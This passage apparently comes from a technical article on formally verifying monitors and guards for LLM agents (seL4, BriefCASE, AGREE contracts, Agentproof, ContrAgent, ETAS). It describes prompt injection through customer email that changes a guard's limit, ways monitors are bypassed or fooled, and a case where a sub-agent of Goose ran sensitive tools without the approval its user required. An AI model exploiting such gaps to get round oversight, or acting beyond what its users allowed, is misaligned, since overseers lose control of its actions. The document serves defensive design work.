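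As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study or published a reply to it, but other researchers are working on the same problem. *AgenticOS* (June 2026) also proposes to enforce agents' limits through an operating system's capabilities, and warns that an agent can leak data through a chain of calls that are each allowed. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies a rule like Alhindi's while the agents run. Its system tracks which kinds of data have reached each agent and shared file, and refuses any step that would complete a dangerous combination. It could let the coordinator add a payee in a session where no agent has read any mail, whereas a check before start-up has to account for every possible session.

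### The trusted base

The model and all the code in the agents' domains are outside the trusted base, which is the main attraction of the design. The following parts have to work correctly:

- the kernel, the hardware and the start-up code;
- the policy file, including its labels, which has to express what the designer intended;
- the generator, the Microkit tool and the initialiser;
- the tools, the extractor and the supervisor;
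- the device drivers;
- the relay, a program on the host computer that passes each agent's conversation to the model and returns the answer.

The relay is the weakest item on this list. It holds the key to the model service, and every conversation passes through it, but it runs outside seL4. All five agents write to it and read from it, yet the check includes no arrows through it. Omitting them is justified only if the relay never mixes up two conversations and the model service keeps no state between requests. Alhindi suggests moving the relay into a virtual machine on seL4, which would at least put its network access into the system description.

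The drivers matter because some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that such a device could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs hold only if its driver has been verified or the device is absent. It also says the confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels. Two agents that share a processor might therefore be able to signal each other through delays, even with no arrow between them.

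The proofs did not cover the kernel that Alhindi used. It was a debug build running on QEMU, a program that imitated a 64-bit Arm computer, and the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists debugging interfaces among the features that no verified version covers. The build also used MCS, a newer version of seL4's scheduling, which provides the agents' time budgets. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the main correctness proof for MCS was complete in July for 64-bit RISC-V processors but still under way for 64-bit Arm. QEMU, rather than the kernel, controlled which network addresses the agents could reach.

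Some of these gaps are closing. In *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (2024), Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues reported automated proofs for Microkit's library and for the translation from system descriptions to capDL, though Alhindi still counts Microkit's system setup as unverified. Later in 2026, the company Proofcraft completed the security proofs for seL4 on 64-bit Arm, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

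A verified build can still fail if an assumption in its proofs is wrong. The July release of seL4 fixed a bug that could crash even verified versions on 32-bit Arm, because the proofs had assumed that one of the kernel's cache operations was correct. Microkit doesn't give its components the capabilities needed to trigger that bug. But the next release, which followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, came with security fixes for Microkit itself, and Alhindi's team had run on an earlier version.

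## How is a monitor placed so that nothing gets around it?

Alhindi's parser protected the payment team because supplier mail could reach the team only through the parser. A guard in front of a payment tool must likewise be the only way to reach the tool, and must remain so when somebody later changes the design. Security researchers worked out most of the requirements for this in the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was another user of the same computer.

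### Three requirements from 1972

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers and run their own programs on them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of these people was malicious and had a legitimate account, so keeping outsiders away wouldn't help. The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

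- Nothing can tamper with it.
- Every attempt goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson adds that any program that skips the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small. GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, failed this requirement. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and the operating system mostly ran with that check switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor didn't help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

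Agents have similar exemptions from monitoring, such as a saved "allow" rule that skips the approval step or a tool that runs on the model provider's servers. Whoever grants these exemptions has to justify trusting them as carefully as they justify trusting the monitor.

An architecture description can supply only part of the evidence. According to Payne, Shackleton and colleagues (2023), in *Using AADL to Assess Architectural Concerns for Cyber Security*, engineers can verify that a security mechanism is correct by examining the mechanism itself. To verify that nothing can bypass it or tamper with it, they have to examine its surroundings, for which the team built tools that work on AADL models. For a guard in front of Pay, the evidence divides roughly like this:

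| Requirement | What the description can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every request goes through it | No described route to Pay avoids the guard | The running system has no other routes |
| Nothing can tamper with it | No untrusted component can write to its rules or approvals | The kernel protects its memory, and its code survives hostile input |
| It is small enough to verify | Which other components it relies on | The size and correctness of all that code |

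Anderson wanted engineers to first prove that a model of the system is secure, and then show that each system built from it matches the model.

### How BriefCASE rewrites a design

BriefCASE is a set of AADL tools that follows much the same order. It came out of Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. An earlier programme, the subject of DARPA's *HACMS*, had protected an unmanned Little Bird helicopter against hacking, and BriefCASE automates techniques from that work. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, describe how engineers use it:

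1. They write an AADL model of the system they want, without added security.
2. Two analysis tools look for weaknesses and propose requirements, for example that a component should receive only well-formed messages. The engineers accept each one or record why they reject it.
3. For an accepted requirement, they choose a transformation. BriefCASE then changes the model, for example by inserting a filter, connecting it and attaching a specification of what it should do.
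4. Other tools check the new model and generate code from it.

There are seven transformations. Their inventors had aircraft in mind, but most have an obvious use in an agent:

| Transformation | Effect | Possible use in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks messages that don't fit a specification | Reject a refund request without a valid order number |
| Monitor | Raises an alert when a stated condition fails | Report an unusual number of refunds |
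| Switch | Blocks messages when a monitor raises an alert | Stop refunds until someone has looked |
| Attestation | Measures software on another computer to decide whether to trust it | Check that a remote tool still runs the reviewed version |
| Virtualization | Moves software into a virtual machine | Isolate an agent that has a shell |
| Proxy | Adds two components that open encrypted web traffic for inspection | Read what an agent's browser sends |
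| seL4 | Adapts the model to the kernel's rules for components | Give each agent its own protection domain |

A BriefCASE monitor only raises an alert, so it needs a switch to stop anything. If a monitor that only receives copies of the requests crashes, payments continue and nobody gets an alert, whereas a crashed filter on the connection to Pay blocks all payments. An attacker might not need to crash the monitor, because a compromised component can use so much processor time that other components never finish their work. BriefCASE prevents this with a fixed schedule that gives each thread its own time slot.

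### The drone and its flight planner

Cofer and colleagues' main example is a surveillance drone. A ground station sends it a task by radio, and an onboard planner turns the task into a flight plan. A waypoint manager then passes the plan in segments to the computer that flies the aircraft. The planner is existing Linux software, which according to *Synthesizing Verified Components for Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (2021) is built on the Air Force Research Laboratory's OpenUxAS. Like an LLM, it handles the complex part of the job but has not been verified.

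The analysis identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack and led to seven new requirements. To meet them, the team changed the model in several places:

- A gate admits messages only from ground stations that have passed attestation, and three filters drop malformed messages from the radio.
- The planner moves, unmodified, into a virtual machine on seL4, so it can affect the other components only through the connections in the model.
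- A filter on the planner's output passes only well-formed flight plans.
- A geofence monitor raises an alert if a plan enters a forbidden zone or leaves the permitted one, and a second monitor does so if the planner stops responding.

The planner's output needs both a filter and a geofence monitor because a well-formed plan can still send the aircraft through a forbidden zone. The team generated the software from the model and ran it on a small commercial board with a verified version of seL4. They report that it withstood a variety of attacks but give no figures for them.

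Placing the filters correctly once isn't enough, since a later change could open a way round them. Awas, a tool that traces information flow through AADL models, can check for this. Sireum's documentation for Awas uses a simpler version of the drone, with a single filter, and asks whether maps from the ground station can reach the flight controller without passing through it. With the names shortened, the query is:

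```
bypass = reach refined paths from GND.send_map
         to UAV.FCTL.waypoint
         with none(FLT:port)
```

The last line keeps only paths that touch none of the filter's ports. An earlier query in the documentation shows that at least one path exists, so an empty result means that every path goes through the filter. This is the same test for mandatory passage as before, but it lists paths instead of searching once.

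Awas also follows declared flows inside components, so an incomplete declaration for an LLM agent would make its search unreliable. If the description of Refund declared only that order records affect payments, the search could miss the path from notes to payments.

BriefCASE also keeps an assurance case, a structured argument for why the system is secure, alongside the model. When an engineer adds a filter, four claims are added to the argument: that the filter's code meets its specification, that the filter is still connected in the right place, that no other flow bypasses it, and that the specification serves its purpose in the system. If someone later adds a connection around the filter, the third claim is no longer supported, even if that person didn't know the filter existed.

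### Filter code that comes with a proof

Hardin, Slind and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Verified Architectural Components for Critical Systems Hosted on a Verified Microkernel*, show how a tool can generate a filter and prove it correct. Their filter accepts a coordinate *c* only if it is well formed, written wf(*c*), which means:

```
 -90 <= latitude  <= 90
-180 <= longitude <= 180
   0 <= altitude  <= 15000
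```

The tool proceeds in four steps:

1. It translates these limits into a regular expression R, a pattern that describes which strings of bytes to accept. A proof-checking program called HOL4 then confirms that, for every coordinate *c*, wf(*c*) ⇔ encode(*c*) ∈ L(R). Here encode(*c*) is the coordinate as it travels in a message, and L(R) is the set of strings that match R.
2. It turns R into a finite automaton, which is a table giving the next state for each current state and incoming byte. A message passes if it ends in an accepting state.
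3. It generates a program that runs each message through the table, with a proof that the program forwards exactly the matching messages and never gets stuck on one. The program is in CakeML, a language whose compiler has its own correctness proof.
4. The CakeML compiler produces the binary.

The ⇔ in step 1 means that the filter lets a coordinate through if and only if it is valid. The proof assumes that messages are at most 256 bytes long and end with a marker byte. It also allows the binary to stop if it runs out of memory, which Hardin and colleagues didn't expect but hadn't ruled out. If a filter in front of Pay stopped, it would at least block the payment.

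The proof doesn't establish that the limits are well chosen. They allow every latitude and longitude on Earth, so the filter blocks impossible coordinates but wouldn't keep the drone out of hostile territory.

Regular expressions also can't check JSON, the format in which models usually make tool calls, or a field whose validity depends on another field. To avoid JSON, the shop could convert each refund request into a short, fixed-length record before it reaches the filter. The converter wouldn't have to be trusted to produce valid records, because the filter checks its output. But a rule that a refund may not exceed the order's price compares two values, so it needs something stronger than a regular expression. SPLAT, the BriefCASE tool that developed from this work, generates both filters and monitors from contracts and can probably check the price rule.

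### The helicopter demonstration

The largest trial of BriefCASE involved the cockpit electronics of the CH-47F, a military transport helicopter. The goal was to let pilots and soldiers connect wireless tablets, partly to show nearby air traffic, without giving attackers a way into the existing systems. Most of the work was done by the Collins Aerospace engineers who normally develop those systems, none of whom had used formal methods before.

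They converted an existing video processor into a gateway between the wireless network and the rest of the cockpit. Filters and monitors on the gateway inspected messages to and from the tablets, and attestation kept out any tablet with altered software. According to the slides in Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, the final demonstration took place in Huntsville, Alabama, in December 2021. The staged attacks included malicious code on a tablet and reports of aircraft that didn't exist, and the responses were to "measure and block" and to "monitor and tag". Tagging a suspicious aircraft seems wiser than hiding it, since the report might be genuine.

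Cofer and colleagues say that the engineers finished on time and within budget, which is good evidence that people outside a research group can use the tools, although the research team helped to write the specifications. It is weaker evidence about security, because the demonstration used a laboratory version of the helicopter's systems and nobody had updated seL4's proofs for its processor. Engineers also wrote the code that decrypted traffic by hand, because it had to work with off-the-shelf networking products. The more complex monitors needed more processing time than expected.

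A company that wants to inspect what an agent's browser sends would also face the encryption problem. A guard that doesn't decrypt the traffic can check where a request is going but not what it contains. Decrypting the traffic gives the guard the same weakness as Ren and Taylor's connectors, because anyone who breaks into it gets the secrets.

### A stray connection into the refund guard

In the refund desk, Guard already stands between Refund and Pay. Suppose the shop gets tired of approving every broken kettle and lets Guard release refunds below a certain limit on its own. Guard reads the limit from a settings file that only the shop's owner can change:

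```
Refund.pay      --> Guard.request
Clerk.decision  --> Guard.approval
Settings.limit  --> Guard.limit
Guard.release   --> Pay.order
```

This design passes the deletion test. Later, a developer moves the limit into Notes, the file the two agents share, to keep everything in one place:

```
Notes.read      --> Guard.limit
```

The design still passes the deletion test because every payment goes through Guard. Guard's code also meets its specification. But a customer's email can now cause Reader to save a new limit of £5,000 in Notes, and Guard will apply that limit. This breaks Anderson's rule against tampering.

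A second search finds the mistake by treating Guard's ports as separate points in the graph and checking which of them an untrusted component can reach. Refund is supposed to reach `Guard.request`. Neither agent should reach `Guard.limit`, but the search finds that both can, through Notes.

The approval port takes more care because Refund has a legitimate route to it through the clerk. Refund's request appears on the clerk's screen and influences the clerk's decision. To check that nothing bypasses the clerk, the program should repeat the deletion test by deleting Clerk from the graph and confirming that no route from Refund to `Guard.approval` remains.

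### What would an agent fall back to?

Control engineers often pair an unverified controller with a simpler one that can take over. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes this arrangement, called Simplex. An advanced controller, which can be learned and unverified, runs the machine. A certified baseline controller performs less well but keeps the machine within a safe region. A decision module, also certified, monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller if the machine could leave that region before the next check.

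Their example is a rover that must never run out of power. Its baseline navigation guarantees that returning to the last power station takes no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving it. If the rover has spent *f* and could spend up to *d* more before the next check, it has to turn back once its battery falls below *f* + 2*d*. It may use *d* going forward and then need *f* + *d* to return. Only the baseline navigation gives this guarantee, so the rover has to switch to it at the same moment the mission planner switches to returning.

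*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests fallbacks such as emergency braking or a safe hover for machines that use LLMs and similar models. It also describes shielding, which rejects or changes individual actions and leaves the advanced controller in charge. Guard is a shield of this kind.

Unlike a drone, money stays where it is if nobody does anything, so the simplest fallback for an agent that handles money is to hold the request and ask a person. Guard can also enforce a daily limit without predicting anything. If it has released a total of *S* today and the limit is *L*, it releases a payment of *x* only if *S* + *x* ≤ *L*. Email has no comparable running total, because a single message can leak everything and nobody can recall it afterwards.

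Holding everything can still cause harm. A supplier may go unpaid, or a customer may not receive a warning about fraud. An attacker could also fill the clerk's queue with false requests until the clerk stops reading them carefully. The two agents also have to switch together, like the rover's two controllers. Otherwise, Refund's payments could be on hold while Reader keeps telling customers that their money is on its way.

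A fuller fallback would be an ordinary refund program like those shops used before LLMs. It might refund only the recorded price, only to the original card, and only after the warehouse has scanned the returned item. It might also email fixed messages to the address on the order. This program would handle fewer cases than the agents, but someone could verify it.

### When the monitor is itself a model

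Some developers have a second LLM review the first one's requests, because no fixed rule can determine whether a complaint sounds genuine. The second model is far too large to meet Anderson's size requirement, and it may read text that an attacker wrote. A safety analysis must therefore treat it as an untrusted component that might approve every request.

A guarantee is still possible if every payment must satisfy a fixed rule before it is released. Let F(*x*) mean that Guard's rule allows payment *x*, and M(*x*) that the model approves it. If Guard releases *x* only when F(*x*) ∧ M(*x*), every released payment satisfies the rule, whatever the model does. The model can only reduce the set of payments that the rule allows. If Guard instead releases *x* when F(*x*) ∨ M(*x*), for example because the model may waive the clerk's approval for routine cases, fooling the model is enough to get any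 payment released. Both versions can have the same components and connections, so telling them apart requires Guard's code or its contract.

The reviewing model should also have no tools and no memory, and its only output port should carry a yes or no to Guard. If it sent explanations back to Refund, it would open another route for injected text and help an attacker improve the next attempt.

The protection the model adds beyond the fixed rule has to be estimated statistically. Suppose that, in tests, Refund obeys one malicious email in 20 and the reviewer misses one bad request in 20. The share of attacks that succeed may be higher than one in 400 (1/20 × 1/20), because the same text may fool both, especially if they run on the same model.

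Zheng and colleagues argue that a model can stay outside the trusted base if a small, trustworthy checker validates its output. For example, the reviewer could name the order and the returned item that justify a refund, and a short program could look them up. They also suggest using models to draft monitoring rules before deployment and checking those rules independently before relying on them. The deployed monitor is then ordinary code, so it does not follow instructions in a customer's email.

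## What can contracts and ordering rules prove?

Two guards can have the same connections but follow different rules, so a description has to record what components do as well as how they are connected. A contract states assumptions about a component's surroundings and what the component guarantees if they hold.

### Combining contracts

*From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (Liu, Backes and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example in AGREE, the contract language for AADL. Component A guarantees that its output is less than twice its input, and it sends that output to component B. B assumes that its input is below 20 and guarantees that its output is less than its input plus 15. If the system receives only numbers below 10, A sends B numbers below 20, so B's assumption holds and the system's output stays below 35. If the system could receive a 12, A might send 23,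 and AGREE would report that B's assumption can fail.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which uses the contracts of A and B without looking inside either component. AGREE applies it level by level, checking that each component's contract follows from the contracts of the parts directly inside it. AGREE takes the contracts at the lowest level as true, so somebody has to verify those parts by other means.

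An LLM is one of these lowest-level parts, and nobody can verify a contract for it. The safe choice is the empty contract, which assumes nothing and guarantees nothing.

### A refund limit that ignores the model

Suppose the shop wants the refunds on an order never to exceed its price. Refund, the agent that requests them, gets the empty contract, so Guard has to do all the work. In AGREE, Guard's contract could look like this:

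```
eq before : int = 0 -> pre(total);
eq total  : int = before + released;
guarantee "stay within the order":
  released = (if request > 0 and before + request <= price
              then request else 0);
```

The expression `0 -> pre(total)` means 0 at the first step and the previous value of `total` after that. At each step, Guard releases the requested amount if it is positive and still fits within the price, and otherwise releases nothing.

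Let *P* be the price, which is fixed and not negative, and let *T*ₙ be the total released after *n* steps. The claim is that *T*ₙ ≤ *P* for every *n*, and the proof is by induction:

- At the start, *T*₀ = 0 ≤ *P*.
- Suppose *T*ₙ ≤ *P* and a request for *x* arrives. If Guard refuses it, the total stays the same, so *T*ₙ₊₁ = *T*ₙ ≤ *P*. If Guard releases it, Guard has already checked that *T*ₙ + *x* ≤ *P*, and this sum is the new total.

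The proof makes no assumption about where *x* came from, so it covers every request Refund could make, including those of a hijacked agent. It doesn't show that a refund is deserved, because Refund could still claim the full price of every order. It also doesn't show that any customer will ever get a refund, because the empty contract allows Refund to do nothing.

The condition `request > 0` is easy to leave out. Without it, a request for −50 would lower the recorded total to −50, and Guard would then release up to 130 on an order of 80. If Pay ignored the negative request, the customer would keep all 130.

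### How AGREE finds a proof

AGREE translates the model and its contracts into Lustre, a language for systems that run in steps. It then runs a model checker such as JKind with a solver such as Z3, according to Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. One of JKind's main methods is k-induction, which for a chosen number *k* makes two checks:

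1. The property holds in the first *k* steps of every run.
2. Whenever the property has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds in the next one.

If both checks succeed, the property always holds. If the first fails, the solver has found a real run that breaks the property. If only the second fails, the checker can try a larger *k*. The refund proof uses *k* = 1.

A larger *k* helps exclude states that can never occur. For example, a Guard might store the total and the amount left on the order. It compares each request with the amount left, pays, and then recalculates the amount left as the price minus the total. For an order of 80, the second check with *k* = 1 includes a state where the total is 80 and the amount left is 50. The total is still within the price, but the next payment could take it to 130, so the check fails. With *k* = 2, there must have been a step before that state,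 and that step would have set the amount left to 0, so the check succeeds.

If Guard instead subtracted each payment from the amount left, increasing *k* wouldn't help, because Guard could stay idle in the impossible state for any number of steps. The engineer would have to add the fact that the total and the amount left always add up to the price, and have the checker prove that too.

### Two refunds of 50 on an order of 80

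The refund proof treats the check, the payment and the update of the total as a single step. Suppose the real program performs them separately, and two requests for 50 arrive together on an order of 80:

| Moment | First request | Second request | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 0; 0 + 50 ≤ 80, so it passes | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads 0; 0 + 50 ≤ 80, so it passes | 0 |
| 3 | Pays 50 and adds it to the total | | 50 |
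| 4 | | Pays 50 and adds it to the total | 100 |

The customer receives 100, even though Guard correctly applied its rule each time to the number it read. The shop could cause this by starting a second copy of Guard on a busy day. Each copy would pass its tests, and AGREE would report success if the description still showed only one Guard.

Guard can prevent this by checking and updating the total in one indivisible database operation before it pays. The first request then raises the total to 50, and Guard rejects the second because 50 + 50 is more than 80. If Guard crashes before paying, the customer has to wait for someone to resolve the problem, but the shop doesn't overpay.

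The proof also assumes that the price comes from Orders, not from Refund's request, and that Pay carries out each released payment once. A service that resends payments could violate the second assumption. The proof further assumes that numbers behave like AGREE's integers, which have no maximum size. Liu and colleagues warn that fixed-size numbers in the real program can change what a contract means. For example, a program that counts pence in signed 16-bit integers can't store a number above 32,767. If a customer has had £200 back on a £300 order and asks for another £200, the total of 40,000 pence could wrap round to −25,536, which is below the price.

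### Contracts for pilots and learned copilots

Engineers have used AGREE on systems that include a person and a component that learns. Bhattacharyya and colleagues modelled the pilot and automated copilot of an air taxi. The copilot compares three position sensors and warns the pilot if one seems unreliable. GPS, for example, can be unreliable between tall buildings. They used AGREE to prove that if the pilot disagrees with the copilot, the system keeps using the same sensor.

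That proof relied on a contract for the copilot and another for the pilot, who was expected to answer warnings. The copilot followed written rules, so the team could translate them for a second model checker, nuXmv, and verify that they met the contract. The pilot's contract could only record how the pilot was expected to behave. The team suggests that a display could enforce some of this behaviour, for instance by greying out a button when the pilot should not press it.

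In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) let the copilot learn when its pilot wants a warning. The copilot's contract requires it to treat a sensor as reliable when the error is in the normal range and as unreliable when the error is in the most serious range. Learning affects only warnings about errors between those ranges, and the AADL model doesn't represent the learning.

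The team then removed the assumption that the pilot always answers. The analysis produced a two-step counterexample in which the system kept using an unreliable sensor, although a reliable one was available, because the pilot had not answered. In the working version, the copilot can change sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds.

A proof that assumes the shop's clerk will answer within an hour would have the same weakness. The copilot's contract is harder to reproduce with an LLM, because nobody can translate an LLM into rules and check them. If an LLM decided when to give warnings, ordinary code would have to enforce the two fixed ranges.

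### Contracts for delegated work

A contract is more useful when an LLM writes a program that someone can examine before it runs. The difficulty is deciding what to ask for. Suppose the shop has a coding agent write the program that sends released refunds to the bank, and tells it that every refund must arrive. The agent could have the program resend each payment until the bank confirms it. But Pay may assume that it never receives the same payment twice, and a test with a fake bank that always confirms immediately would never trigger a second attempt.

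Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, calculate the missing requirement instead of relying on someone to remember it. Let the whole system assume *A* and guarantee *G*, and let the existing parts together assume *A*′ and guarantee *G*′. Apart from a technical clause for runs in which the assumptions fail, the new part's contract is:

```
assume:     A  and  G'
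guarantee:  G  and  A'
```

The new part may rely on what its neighbours guarantee, but it must also guarantee what they assume. Contract theorists call this requirement the quotient. It is the least demanding requirement that still makes the whole system correct.

The team tested the idea on a simulated warehouse robot that has to stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. The missing part was the robot's steering program. One of its neighbours, the vision system, is accurate only if the robot turns slowly while a person is in view. Of 384 possible steering designs, 12 passed tests based on the calculated requirement, and all 12 were safe under the worst conditions that the neighbours' contracts allow. When the tests were based on the robot's mission alone, 112 designs passed, and 88 of those were unsafe.

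A version of the language model Qwen had to supply the steering program. None of the programs it wrote passed the tests, so it chose a design from the menu instead. It chose a safe design when given the calculated requirement. When given only the mission, its first choice was also safe, but three of twenty further choices were unsafe. It also chose a safe design when given an ordinary written description that included the neighbours' limits, so plain language may be enough if the writer leaves nothing out.

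The calculated requirement can also be too strict in practice. The team has to restate it in terms of what the steering program can observe, with margins for error. When they allowed the vision system to be slower, no design they tried met the restated requirement, even though some were safe.

### Does a measured failure rate survive an adversary?

Another approach is to give the LLM a contract that holds with some probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for an agent such as a care robot. One layer compares the plan with the user's wishes and the rules, another decides whether the robot is certified to act in the current situation, and the third controls its movements. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

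Pr(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the layers tend to fail together. Shared failures help here because every layer has to work, so two failures in the same run affect only one run instead of two. Shared failures are a much bigger problem when a second layer is supposed to catch the first layer's mistakes.

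The weak point is the estimate of 99%. Bensalem and colleagues explain that the standard statistical methods don't apply because the steps of an agent's run depend on one another. The rates also need measuring again whenever the model changes, and one adversarial prompt may defeat several layers that use the same model.

The warehouse robot shows that a failure rate measured under ordinary conditions can mislead. If *N* independent runs under ordinary conditions all succeed, the failure rate under those conditions is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), with 95% confidence. For 30 runs, that is 9.5%. One of the unsafe designs completed all 30 of its ordinary runs without a violation, so it had the same upper bound as the safe design. Damera and colleagues then searched for difficult conditions that the neighbours' contracts allowed. Under those conditions, that design failed in 6 of 22 runs, and the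 robot once came within 0.14 metres of the worker.

An attacker does this kind of searching on purpose. A failure rate describes a particular mix of inputs, and the attacker chooses a different mix. Adaptive attacks beat two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested about 95% of the time. If they beat the first of the three layers at that rate, its *p*₁ would fall to 0.05 and the bound on the whole system would fall from 97% to 3%.

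A measured rate probably won't stay accurate against an adversary unless the measurement included attacks as good as the adversary's. It is still useful for planning, such as estimating how many requests the clerk will have to review. The refund limit doesn't have this problem because its proof doesn't use a rate.

### Agentproof and the order of steps

Besides limiting amounts, the shop may want to control the order of events, for example by requiring an approval before every payment. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks such rules before an agent runs. It reads workflows written in four popular agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK.

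Agentproof's graph differs from a flow graph. Its nodes are steps, and an arrow from *u* to *v* means that *v* may run after *u*. Each node has a kind, such as a model call, a tool, a person or a router (a step that chooses where to go next). Agentproof makes six structural checks:

1. The workflow can reach every exit from the start.
2. Every step it can reach has a route to some exit.
3. No step except an exit is a dead end.
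4. Every arrow out of a router has a condition.
5. The workflow includes a human step.
6. Every tool step names its tools.

When a check fails, Agentproof usually prints a path that shows the fault. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails still work, so a test might miss the mistake.

The fifth check accepts a human step anywhere in the workflow, even after the payment, so it is weaker than it sounds. An optional version applies the deletion test to the human steps to find any sensitive tool that the workflow can reach without a human step.

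Agentproof turns each ordering rule into a finite automaton with a state that means "violated". It then searches pairs (*v*, *q*), where *v* is a step in the workflow and *q* is a state of the automaton. At each pair, it updates *q* based on the event at *v*, then follows every arrow out of *v* with the new state. If the search reaches the violated state, the path that led there is a counterexample. There are at most |*V*| × |*Q*| pairs, or 24 for a workflow of 12 steps and an automaton with two states.

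Xavier and colleagues tried this on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. Five had structural defects, including a group of brainstorming agents that could never stop, and ten had no human step. They note that these figures show what the program can detect, not how common such faults are. A missing human step may also be harmless in a low-risk workflow. The search for ordering faults found one missing review that their random simulated runs had not exposed.

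The program also has to read the workflow correctly. In 27 tests it found every step and every arrow, but these tests used stubs, simplified stand-ins for real framework objects. Recovering graphs from real code at scale is harder. With LangGraph, the program recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would mistake a step called `manager_approval` for a model call and raise a false alarm. It might also mistake a step called `humanize_reply` for a human step, which is worse because it could hide a missing approval.

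Even a perfect graph is of little help if a single model can call any tool at any time. Every order of calls is then possible, so the search will always find a path on which payment comes first, and the rule has to be enforced while the agent runs.

### Deploy first, approve later

One of the 15 rules that Xavier and colleagues wrote is about deploying new software, and its name is "deploy approval":

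```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

The F stands for "eventually". This is a response rule, which requires one event to follow another. Its automaton starts in an idle state, moves to a waiting state after a deployment, and returns to idle after an approval. It reaches the violated state only if a second deployment happens while it is waiting.

A workflow that deploys the software and then asks for approval therefore passes. So does one that deploys once and finishes without any approval. The company presumably wanted a precedence rule, which requires one event to come before another. In temporal logic, it can be written as

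```
(not deploy) W approve
```

Here W means "weak until". No deployment may happen until there has been an approval, and if there is never an approval, there may never be a deployment. After the first approval, however, this rule allows any number of deployments. To require a new approval each time, the automaton needs to remember whether it has an unused one:

| State | After "approve" | After "deploy" |
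|---|---|---|
| No unused approval | Unused approval | Violated |
| Unused approval | Unused approval | No unused approval |

Agentproof's rule language can't express either version directly. It has no operators that refer to the past, and its "until" can't take a "not". Xavier and colleagues report that none of their 15 rules needed anything outside the language, but the deployment rule seems to be an exception. They also concede that the same people wrote the rules and the language.

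Precedence rules are also easier to enforce than response rules. A monitor can block a payment that has no approval before it, but it can never determine mid-run that a response rule has failed, because the response might still come. ContrAgent, the monitor in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), therefore keeps unfinished obligations open. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any that remain and counts them as violations if the agent still does not meet them.

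The tests used customer-service tasks with written procedures. Without protection, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided forbidden actions in 32% of the tasks where it should have. ContrAgent raised this to 98%, while success on permitted tasks barely changed, from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedures in the prompt instead achieved 94%. With a weaker model, the prompt's figure dropped to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, as expected when ordinary code makes the decision.

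Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) offer a more general list in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*. The paper's current version has 16 properties for the host agent, which divides the user's request into subtasks, and 14 for the life of each subtask. Some are precedence rules, such as the rule that the host may call an outside agent or tool only after validating it. Others are response rules, such as the rule that every subtask eventually produces a result.

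An untrusted agent can break that second rule by never answering. Proving the rule would require the host to have a timeout that turns silence into an error, and the error would have to count as a result. Another rule lets the host answer the user only after it has started every subtask, but the host could satisfy this and still answer before any subtask had finished.

### Approval for a different payment

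Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, built precedence into a programming language for agents. In their main example, a model proposes a change to some software and a person has to approve it:

```
spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply;
```

The rule forbids any request to change the software before a request for approval. The compiler works out every order in which the program might make these requests. If all of them obey the rule, it accepts the program, and if all of them break it, it rejects the program. If only some obey, it leaves a monitor in the program to block violations. The rule also covers requests from any agent the program delegates work to. Tan and colleagues cite a case without this coverage, in which a user of the agent Goose had required approval for sensitive tools, but a second agent that Goose started ran them without asking for approval.

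The ETAS rule proves less than its name suggests because it only requires a *request* for approval. A program that requested approval, was refused and made the change anyway would still satisfy the rule, and one request is enough for any number of later changes. In the full example, an `if` statement checks the answer, and the system that runs the program separately checks that the person consented to this particular change.

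That last check matters because an approval step doesn't bind the approval to the call that follows. Suppose the clerk approves a refund of £20 for a broken kettle, and Refund then requests £200 for somebody else's television. The approval came before the payment, as the rule requires. The same thing can happen with two software versions, A and B:

| Sequence | Agentproof's response rule | One approval first | Matching approval each time |
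|---|---|---|---|
| approve A, deploy A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| deploy A, approve A | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| deploy A | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| approve A, deploy B | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| approve A, deploy A, deploy A | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

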